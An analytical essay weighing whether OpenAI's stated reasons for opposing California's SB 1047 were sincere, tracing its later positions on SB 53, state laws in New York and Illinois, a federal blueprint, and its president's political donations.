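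Anthropic's letter supports the two former employees on the bill's central requirement. Amodei wrote that the bill's safety protocols were similar to frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. He added that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about those frameworks or their test results.

But accountability makes a big difference. A man might sincerely promise his wife that he will run every morning, but object if she proposes to fine him for each run he misses. He may be worried about mornings when he's ill, or about who decides whether he was ill enough. Or he may plan to stay in bed. His objection doesn't show which is true, though it would help if he said which mornings he had in mind.

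Kwon didn't name any test, audit or deadline that OpenAI would find too hard to meet. He also didn't mention the whistleblower protections, even though OpenAI had apologized for its exit agreements only three months earlier and Lofgren, whom he quoted with approval, supported the protections.

Saunders and Kokotajlo gave an example of why a company's own promises might not be enough. They said OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 prematurely in India, "in direct violation" of its internal safety procedures. If that's right, OpenAI broke one of its own rules, which no outsider could enforce. That's a good argument for the bill, but it doesn't show that Kwon disbelieved his reasons for opposing it.

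### Altman's earlier calls for regulation

In their reply, Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of hypocrisy, writing that he had repeatedly called for AI regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They cited his May 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he called for government intervention, and quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "obviously" comply with and "aggressively support all regulation".

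The second quotation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from a private email about starting an AI lab that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, nine years earlier and before the company existed. He presumably didn't mean that he would back every bill a legislature might write. The testimony is fairer evidence because he gave it in public as OpenAI's chief executive. But he was talking to Congress, so it is reasonably consistent with Kwon's view that Congress should make the rules.

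A company can consistently want federal rules and oppose a state bill, but if it really wants federal rules, it should be able to say roughly what they should be. Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported federal regulation that balanced benefits and risks and kept the US ahead. He could easily have told Wiener that OpenAI would accept the same protocols, audits and whistleblower protections from Congress, which would have shown that it objected only to who was making the rules.

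Kwon suggested that the states deal with bias in hiring and with deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants. This division can be defended on principle, since bias in hiring is a more local problem than biological weapons. But it also left the safety of frontier models to a Congress that had passed no binding rules for them, and gave the states a part in building infrastructure that OpenAI needed.

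Others besides OpenAI also seemed to change their minds. Fortune reported "frantic pushback" against the bill from across the industry, including from some companies and AI leaders who had earlier called for regulation. People may find a rule more attractive before it is written, because they can still imagine the version they would like.

OpenAI didn't answer the two men in detail. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), a spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position" and pointed to Kwon's letter. But Kwon had written that letter a day before Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote theirs, so it contained no reply to them on whether the federal bills were adequate or whether the preemption clause met his concern.

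A few days later, Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was, in a way, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", which was to use voluntary commitments as a template for law. SB 1047 came close to carrying out that plan, because it would have required the kind of safety framework that companies had already adopted.

It is less clear whose plan it was. As a governance researcher, Kokotajlo was well placed to know what his colleagues hoped for, but not what Altman had agreed to. The plan, as he described it, also did not require the law to come from a state. A planning document from 2022 would be much stronger evidence than his memory.

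In the letter, he and Saunders wrote that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith", which is slightly more careful than an outright accusation of bad faith because it describes how the complaints looked. They did look poor. Kwon relied on federal bills that required almost nothing of OpenAI, and ignored a clause that dealt with much of his main objection. But a lobbyist who believes his main argument will often add weaker ones because they might persuade somebody, and a governor may care more about jobs than about which agency understands pathogens. Of the four tests for telling honest reasons from convenient ones, the most useful here is whether OpenAI would apply its argument when it was inconvenient, for example by supporting a strict federal law, which Congress hadn't given it the chance to do by September 2024.

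### Anthropic, under similar incentives

Anthropic competed with OpenAI for customers, investors and researchers, and the bill would have covered its largest models too. Several weeks before Kwon's letter, Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it.

The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, lists some of Anthropic's requests in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the planned regulator, criminal penalties, penalties for violations that hadn't caused harm or an imminent risk, and identity checks on customers who bought huge amounts of computing power.

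Wiener accepted many of these changes, though the identity checks stayed. On August 21 Amodei told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. He still had concerns about the auditors and about the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred. He also called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive".

Saunders and Kokotajlo held up Anthropic as the better example, although they disagreed with some of the changes it had requested. They made its position sound slightly firmer than it was. Anthropic had written that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", but they left out "likely" when they quoted it. Amodei also never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He set out the pros and cons and left the decision to the governor.

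The comparison still makes OpenAI look worse. Amodei went through the bill's provisions one by one, so readers could see what would change Anthropic's mind, and Anthropic did become more favorable after Wiener amended the bill. Kwon objected to any state regulation of frontier models, so no amendment could have satisfied him. That position is legitimate, but it's also convenient for a company that doesn't want to discuss the details. Kwon did thank Wiener's staff for several months of engagement with OpenAI, and a record of what the company asked for in those conversations would help a lot.

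Anthropic's support doesn't prove that its motives were purer. Brice describes it as a company that markets itself as safety focused, so opposing the best-known AI safety bill in the country would have been embarrassing. Anthropic had also helped rewrite the bill, and a company may benefit from a law that forces its rivals to do what it already does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, supporting a costly safety bill cut the odds of motivated reasoning to a quarter, but the reduction should be smaller here because this bill may not have cost Anthropic much.

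But OpenAI had a safety framework too, so it would have had some of the same advantage over less careful rivals. A frontier company with a lot of money at stake could decide that the amended bill was probably worth having, so not every company in OpenAI's position was bound to oppose it. This doesn't show that OpenAI was dishonest, and Amodei didn't suggest it was. He thought experts disagreed about SB 1047 partly because of a "genuinely difficult dilemma": AI was moving so fast that regulation was urgent but nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best.

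### Opponents outside the AI companies

Many people outside the AI companies also opposed SB 1047, which weakens the suspicion that the companies opposed it out of self-interest. But most of these other opponents also had something at stake.

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, is the most important because Kwon relied on her. She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. There were no standard tests yet for whether a model might cause a critical harm, so companies would face liability based on guidance that didn't exist. She thought lawmakers should pay more attention to existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, if they might be liable for what others did with them.

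Her committee has jurisdiction over AI, so she had an obvious reason to want Congress to handle it. She also represented part of Silicon Valley, where many voters work in technology. But she hadn't always sided with the federal government against California, as the privacy laws show, and she gave Wiener credit for his good intentions and his amendments.

One of her early objections was wrong about the final bill. On August 7 she warned that "kill switches" would wreck the businesses that people build on open models, because no entrepreneur would rely on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. The final text required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. When she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote again on August 19, after the main amendments, they no longer made the kill switch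 argument. They still opposed the bill but supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting.

Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that the bill would strengthen the largest AI companies by making it harder for small ones to compete and by letting a few big firms influence their regulators. OpenAI is unlikely to have opposed the bill for those reasons. Lofgren and Eshoo's opposition therefore shows that informed people could reject SB 1047 in good conscience, but it supports Kwon's reasons less than his letter implied.

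The open-source groups Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) made a more specific complaint in a letter to Wiener a week before the main amendments. They supported the goal of responsible AI and asked him to improve the bill so that it wouldn't harm open-source developers. Hugging Face had a commercial interest because it makes money from hosting models that other people share. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had much less money at stake.

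Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li said the bill would hurt smaller developers who were already at a disadvantage, and Pelosi cited her when opposing it. Li's academic position made her sound disinterested, but Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that neither her article nor the politicians who cited it mentioned her own billion-dollar AI start-up. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against the bill. Li may have held the same view before she founded the company, but readers deserved to know about the start-up.

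Andreessen Horowitz had the most obvious interest, since it invests in AI companies. In its letter to Wiener, the firm accepted that he wanted to protect Californians but said the bill would hinder innovation and investment (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). LAist reported that more than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The cost threshold would have exempted almost every start-up, but some built their products on larger companies' open models and worried about losing access to them.

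NetChoice (2024), a trade association whose members include large internet companies, joined a group letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories accepted that supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but thought no amendment could fix a law that regulated how people develop models instead of how they misuse them. This is a serious objection, whatever NetChoice's interests. Supporters had the serious reply that a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon won't obey a law against misuse, so the developer may be the only person involved whom a regulator can influence.

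This kind of motive-hunting can easily go too far. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander speculates that Pelosi opposed the bill because her investments leaned towards AI, or because Wiener might run against her daughter for her seat in Congress. He presents both theories as conspiratorial, and he based much of his account on anonymous supporters of the bill. With enough searching, one can find an interest behind almost any position on SB 1047, including that of Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had publicly staked their reputations on the claim that OpenAI couldn't be trusted.

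### The staff who supported the bill

On September 9, with the bill on Newsom's desk, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported about 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Thirty-seven of the signatories contradicted their employer's position.

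They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Some of them would have had to do this work, so they were unusually well placed to judge whether it was feasible.

The 37 signatories who contradicted their employers are more informative than the best-known ones, because they took more of a risk. They still had managers to answer to, and many of them presumably owned shares. Hinton had left Google, and Leike had moved to Anthropic, which thought the bill was probably beneficial. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, was agreeing with Musk.

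The 37 people also complicate Kokotajlo's theory about incentives, but they are a tiny share of the workforce at companies this size. Other employees may have agreed and kept quiet, thought the bill was a mistake, or never read it.

The statement also doesn't address Kwon's main argument. An engineer can know that her company is able to test its models for dangerous capabilities without knowing whether California or Congress should require the tests.

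### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 49 votes to 15, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this was an argument for covering more models, whereas Kwon wanted California not to regulate frontier models.

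Alexander doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view, since opponents had mostly demanded that the bill spare small developers. That goes a bit too far, because critics of an earlier draft had already found the same weakness in the threshold as Newsom. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, they complained that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation entirely. But they wanted Wiener to rewrite the bill substantially or withdraw it, not extend it to cheaper models.

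Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She repeated that AI was a matter for the federal government and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

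## Whether the companies' later policy positions fit the reasons they gave

Kwon's 2024 letter said OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 because the federal government should make the rules. If that was the company's reason, it should have gone on to ask the federal government for rules.

Suppose a teenager tells his mother that she can't set his curfew because that's his father's job. If he then asks his father for a curfew, he probably meant it, but if he only asks his father to promise that his mother won't set one, he probably just wants to stay out late. This is harder to judge if his father has meanwhile said he doesn't believe in curfews, since even a sincere boy might not bother to ask.

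### What OpenAI asked Washington for in 2025

Kwon had cited President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that the federal government was already acting. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and in March Insurance Journal (2025) noted that there was still almost no federal legislation on AI. A company that had relied on the order now had a good reason to ask for something more lasting.

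When the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested in the company's submission that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Federal experts would test models and share classified intelligence about threats. In exchange, participating companies would get liability protections and federal preemption of state rules on "frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than five months earlier, so Lehane was presumably worried about similar bills in the future.

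In his proposals on regulation, Lehane didn't ask Congress to make anyone test a model, publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. He was willing to ask for a federal law, since he noted that preemption would need an act of Congress, but that law would bind the states and leave OpenAI free to choose whether to take those safety steps.

The best defence is that the government no longer believed in binding rules for AI companies. The new administration wanted American dominance in AI, and lobbyists ask a government for things it might grant. Voluntary testing may have been the most safety anyone could get from the White House that spring. But this explains OpenAI's request for voluntary testing much better than its request to preempt state laws. OpenAI could have asked for the tests and left state laws alone until Congress wrote its own rules.

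The submission is strong evidence that in early 2025 OpenAI cared more about avoiding state rules than getting federal ones. It can't show whether Kwon knew this about his company when he wrote to Wiener. Lehane has at least kept repeating Kwon's argument about federal expertise.

### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, it requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt.

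While the bill was pending, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, evaluate its models. It would therefore have satisfied California through steps it had already taken or announced.

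Lehane had a reasonable point about duplication. He wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and filing the same plan twice makes nobody safer. But the more similar the rules were, the less extra work OpenAI would have needed to do to follow California's too. A developer could also have ignored the European code and relied on a voluntary federal agreement.

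He added that states, "if genuinely interested in safety", should encourage companies to work with the agencies best equipped to test models, though his own company's sincerity was in question.

When OpenAI (2025) published the letter, it called for "clear national standards" instead of a patchwork of state rules. There were no binding national standards for California to copy, so the letter fits a wish for lighter rules better than a wish for federal ones. The letter is weaker evidence than the submission to the White House because the European code was a real commitment.

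Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the California legislature passed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not support it until after he had signed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, so both companies began with much the same preference. Anthropic concluded that California should act until Congress did, as one would expect of a company that wants rules but can't get them from its preferred regulator.

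OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, over his work on the bill, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. OpenAI was fighting Musk's lawsuit at the time, and a company in litigation may demand documents from anyone it suspects of helping the other side. But Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly criticized its subpoenas to nonprofits that October. His objection carries more weight than one from a rival or a campaigner because he still worked at OpenAI and his job concerned its mission. The subpoenas suggest that OpenAI was willing to treat its critics roughly, but people can do that for a cause they believe in.

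### Whether developers left California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a first test of Kwon's warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. OpenAI, at least, has stayed. Its late August letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026) had the same San Francisco address as its letter a year earlier. OpenAI had also just asked California to make SB 53 stricter, which suggests that the law was not driving the company away.

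One company's location isn't enough to show whether a forecast about the whole industry was right. A proper test would compare how many AI companies and engineers left California in 2026 with how many left in earlier years, and with departures from other parts of the technology industry, since people also leave because of taxes and rents. It would also check whether developers offered any models in other states but withheld them from Californians.

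Even if nobody left California, that would be only modest evidence against Kwon, because SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047, the bill he was writing about. SB 53 exempts the small start-ups that opponents of SB 1047 worried about, and it doesn't require outside audits. Politico describes California's and New York's laws as avoiding new legal liabilities and massive financial penalties. A company might readily accept SB 53 but still have left over a fine worth 30% of its computing costs.

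Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would keep their states from profiting from AI. Both governors could veto a bill, so OpenAI had a reason to warn them about lost business whether or not that was why it objected. The warning seems to have been chosen for its audience, which fits rationalization fairly well, but Lehane may also have believed it.

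### New York and Illinois

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was no longer trying to stop states from regulating AI. Under a new plan that Lehane called "reverse federalism", large states would pass matching laws on catastrophic risk. Together these laws would amount to a national standard that Congress could later adopt.

This was a big change from 2024, when Kwon objected to any state regulating frontier models. Lehane explained the change to Politico by saying that states like California were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was "what kind". Someone who sincerely prefers national rules could accept matching state laws as the next best thing while Congress is deadlocked. But Congress wasn't doing much in 2024 either, and OpenAI could have offered then to help make California's law a model for other states.

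The title of Stan (2026), *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sums up one theory of what companies like OpenAI want. OpenAI's record better fits the opposite theory, that its lobbying is about the rules. It has pointed regulators to Washington, then to Brussels, then to a group of states, while consistently asking for one set of rules that wasn't too heavy. That is a respectable goal, but it differs from Kwon's main argument, which was that states were the wrong regulator.

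New York's RAISE Act doesn't show clearly whether OpenAI wanted consistent state rules or weak ones. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the act by pressing Hochul to match it closely to California's law. Hochul's office didn't comment, and Newsom's spokesperson rejected the idea that any one company had an outsized role in his decisions. A company that feared a patchwork of state laws would want New York to copy California, but so would one that wanted weak rules, because California's were weaker.

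The Illinois case separates the two better. OpenAI first backed a bill there, SB 3444, and PPC Land reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, from OpenAI's global affairs team, testified in favour. The bill would have shielded AI companies from liability for some catastrophes if they met conditions such as having a public safety plan. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the approach was markedly weak and that the bill was unlikely to pass.

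Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. But Lehane himself had asked the White House for "liability protections" a year earlier, so the shield was close to something he had wanted. That makes his explanation hard to believe, though a busy lobbying team may have missed the clause.

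Then OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a much tougher bill. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. They must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who reports one and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn had asked for a similar channel, but they wanted it to reach people outside the company too.

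Calvin said he had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He was "pleasantly surprised", and thought the company might be deliberately changing its approach after finding that the earlier one wasn't working.

When a critic predicts the worst of a company and turns out to be wrong, that is unusually good evidence in the company's favor. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is the best sign in its record on state laws that it will accept real obligations. The audits don't start until 2028, and OpenAI wants Congress to replace the state laws, but it wants Congress to require audits too.

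### OpenAI's federal blueprint

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. The law would also require companies to assess severe risks, protect their unreleased models from theft and hire an outside auditor every year.

Much of this looks familiar from SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024 | The law OpenAI proposed in 2026 |
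|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, with trade secrets removed | Published, with trade secrets removed |
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Required, with no deadline named |
| Testing before release | By the developer | By the developer and CAISI |
| A model that fails | Developer must not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Developer decides and explains its response |
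| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing costs, then 30% | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts |
| State laws on the same risks | Not affected | Preempted |

So OpenAI was willing to accept similar duties from Congress. This is the strongest evidence in the company's favour, and it somewhat weakens the view that OpenAI would never ask for binding rules.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would be stronger evidence if the company had written it in 2024. By June 2026, California and New York had already passed laws and Illinois was about to, so OpenAI would face rules even without a federal law. A federal law would give it one set of rules instead of several, with audits it had already accepted in Illinois, so it had much less to lose by asking for one. The company may have learned a lot about AI risk in those two years, but it also had more incentive to support a federal law.

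The biggest difference is over what happens when a model fails. OpenAI wants CAISI to recommend fixes but "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. For example, if CAISI could finish six evaluations a year and companies submitted fifteen models (invented numbers), nine could be released without a finished test. The Institute for Security and Technology observes in its annotated reading of the blueprint that the tests would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do them.

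OpenAI would reply that a new agency with a veto and too few experts could delay useful models for months. It wanted CAISI to take on powers gradually, and thought a single gatekeeper was a bad idea. The worry about delays is sensible while CAISI still has to hire most of the people it needs, but it doesn't explain why CAISI should never get the power to block a release, even once it was good at its job.

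The institute also worried that if Congress preempted state laws first, there might be a period with no working rules. Preemption takes one vote, but developing tests for loss of control and training auditors will take years. OpenAI did ask that preemption wait until the federal framework was in place, which is much better than its March 2025 request.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic would be one of the first companies hurt by that power, so its proposal is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's. But as with SB 1047, strict rules would also suit Anthropic's image and business.

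A bipartisan bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan has since given OpenAI something closer to a real choice. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it a productive step with many provisions "worthy of support". The praise is warm but leaves him plenty of room to object later. In the same post, he warned states against "policy creep", meaning requirements beyond those California, New York and Illinois had in common.

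### Asking California for more

OpenAI itself went against that advice a few weeks later. On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models that companies are still training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents such as break-ins, and strengthen security throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

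The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in California's law, which didn't require OpenAI to report what its unreleased models had done. The company disclosed the incident anyway.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could become a "moat" by imposing costs that start-ups can't afford. OpenAI made a similar argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. But the law covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so the barrier would mostly affect companies that are already very large. Kimura was thinking of a future in which the rules also covered smaller firms. He accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they created a moat.

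Some explanations for OpenAI's request are less flattering than a moat. The company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and it was already building the monitoring it wanted the law to require. It asked for the changes in the last days of the legislative session, when it wasn't clear that they could pass in time. Calvin welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53.

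Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two years before, wrote in *The Guardian*, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. He's right that this is inconsistent, but OpenAI had new evidence about its own models, and it's better to change your mind after an accident than not to. The request for regulation is modest evidence of sincerity, at least about the danger of hacking.

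A week later OpenAI supported SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. It would require companies to work out users' ages, give parents more control and undergo independent audits. This support is very weak evidence about why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, because Kwon had been happy for states to deal with more local harms, and OpenAI told Newsom that its own product for teenagers already did much of what SB 1119 required.

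### Brockman's money

The political spending of Brockman, OpenAI's president, is harder to reconcile with the blueprint. In August 2025, two weeks after Lehane's letter to Newsom, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of political committees called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to spend $100 million helping politicians friendly to AI and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

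Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge found from election records that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that wants tighter regulation, together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

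That same month, OpenAI recommended in its blueprint that Congress build on three state laws, including Bores's RAISE Act. At the time, a group funded by the company's president was trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

Brockman's money isn't OpenAI's, and donors don't choose every target. He might also have liked the final version of the law but disliked Bores's original. Still, as with the mortgage bankers' houses, what a person does with $25 million of his own money is a good guide to what he wants. The donation suggests that Brockman thought heavy regulation would do harm, which counts strongly against the idea that he wanted strict federal rules. It doesn't make him a hypocrite about everything, since someone can fear both AI and what legislators will do about it.

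He kept up both positions in the autumn. He and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump, promising to work with "independent auditors". Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending millions to elect members of Congress who opposed restrictions on AI, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026).

By then many of Brockman's employees were fed up. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI workers' political donations lined up with Anthropic's side of the argument. Around the start of October, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely,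 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, credited pressure from staff. Brockman reportedly called the matter "so much of a distraction", which is a reason to stop giving but doesn't show that he changed his mind.

The staff who backed SB 1047 and the OpenAI workers who donated to the other side both complicate Kokotajlo's theory about incentives, though nobody knows what the rest of the staff thought.

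On Anthropic's side, Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems, because a group that receives money for public education can spend its other donations on something else. Unlike Brockman's spending, Anthropic's matches its public position on regulation.

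### Calls to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort on pacing tools. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown and much easier for people with different views to agree on.

After OpenAI paused some of its training in August, a reporter asked one of them, who works at Google DeepMind, whether the pause made government action seem less necessary. The employee said no, because only the leading companies were in a position to ease off: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

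OpenAI's leaders moved in the same direction. In August, Lehane said he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing, which he hoped to see early in 2027. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

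In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI was asking for voluntary tests and protection from state laws. Companies rarely propose limits on their own main product, and a limit on the most capable models would affect OpenAI before almost anyone else. The proposal therefore makes it less likely that its leaders had been pretending to worry about AI.

But a shared limit, like a shared slowdown, could protect the leading companies' position. Public opinion had also shifted. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI political committees supported in November's elections lost, and that Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election bet. Fighting regulation had started to look expensive, so asking for some was less of a sacrifice than it would have been two years earlier.

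These proposals are therefore only moderate evidence that the concern about the danger is sincere and, like the training pauses, even weaker evidence about 2024. OpenAI could now show its sincerity most convincingly by holding back a model under one of these limits while a competitor remains free to release its own.
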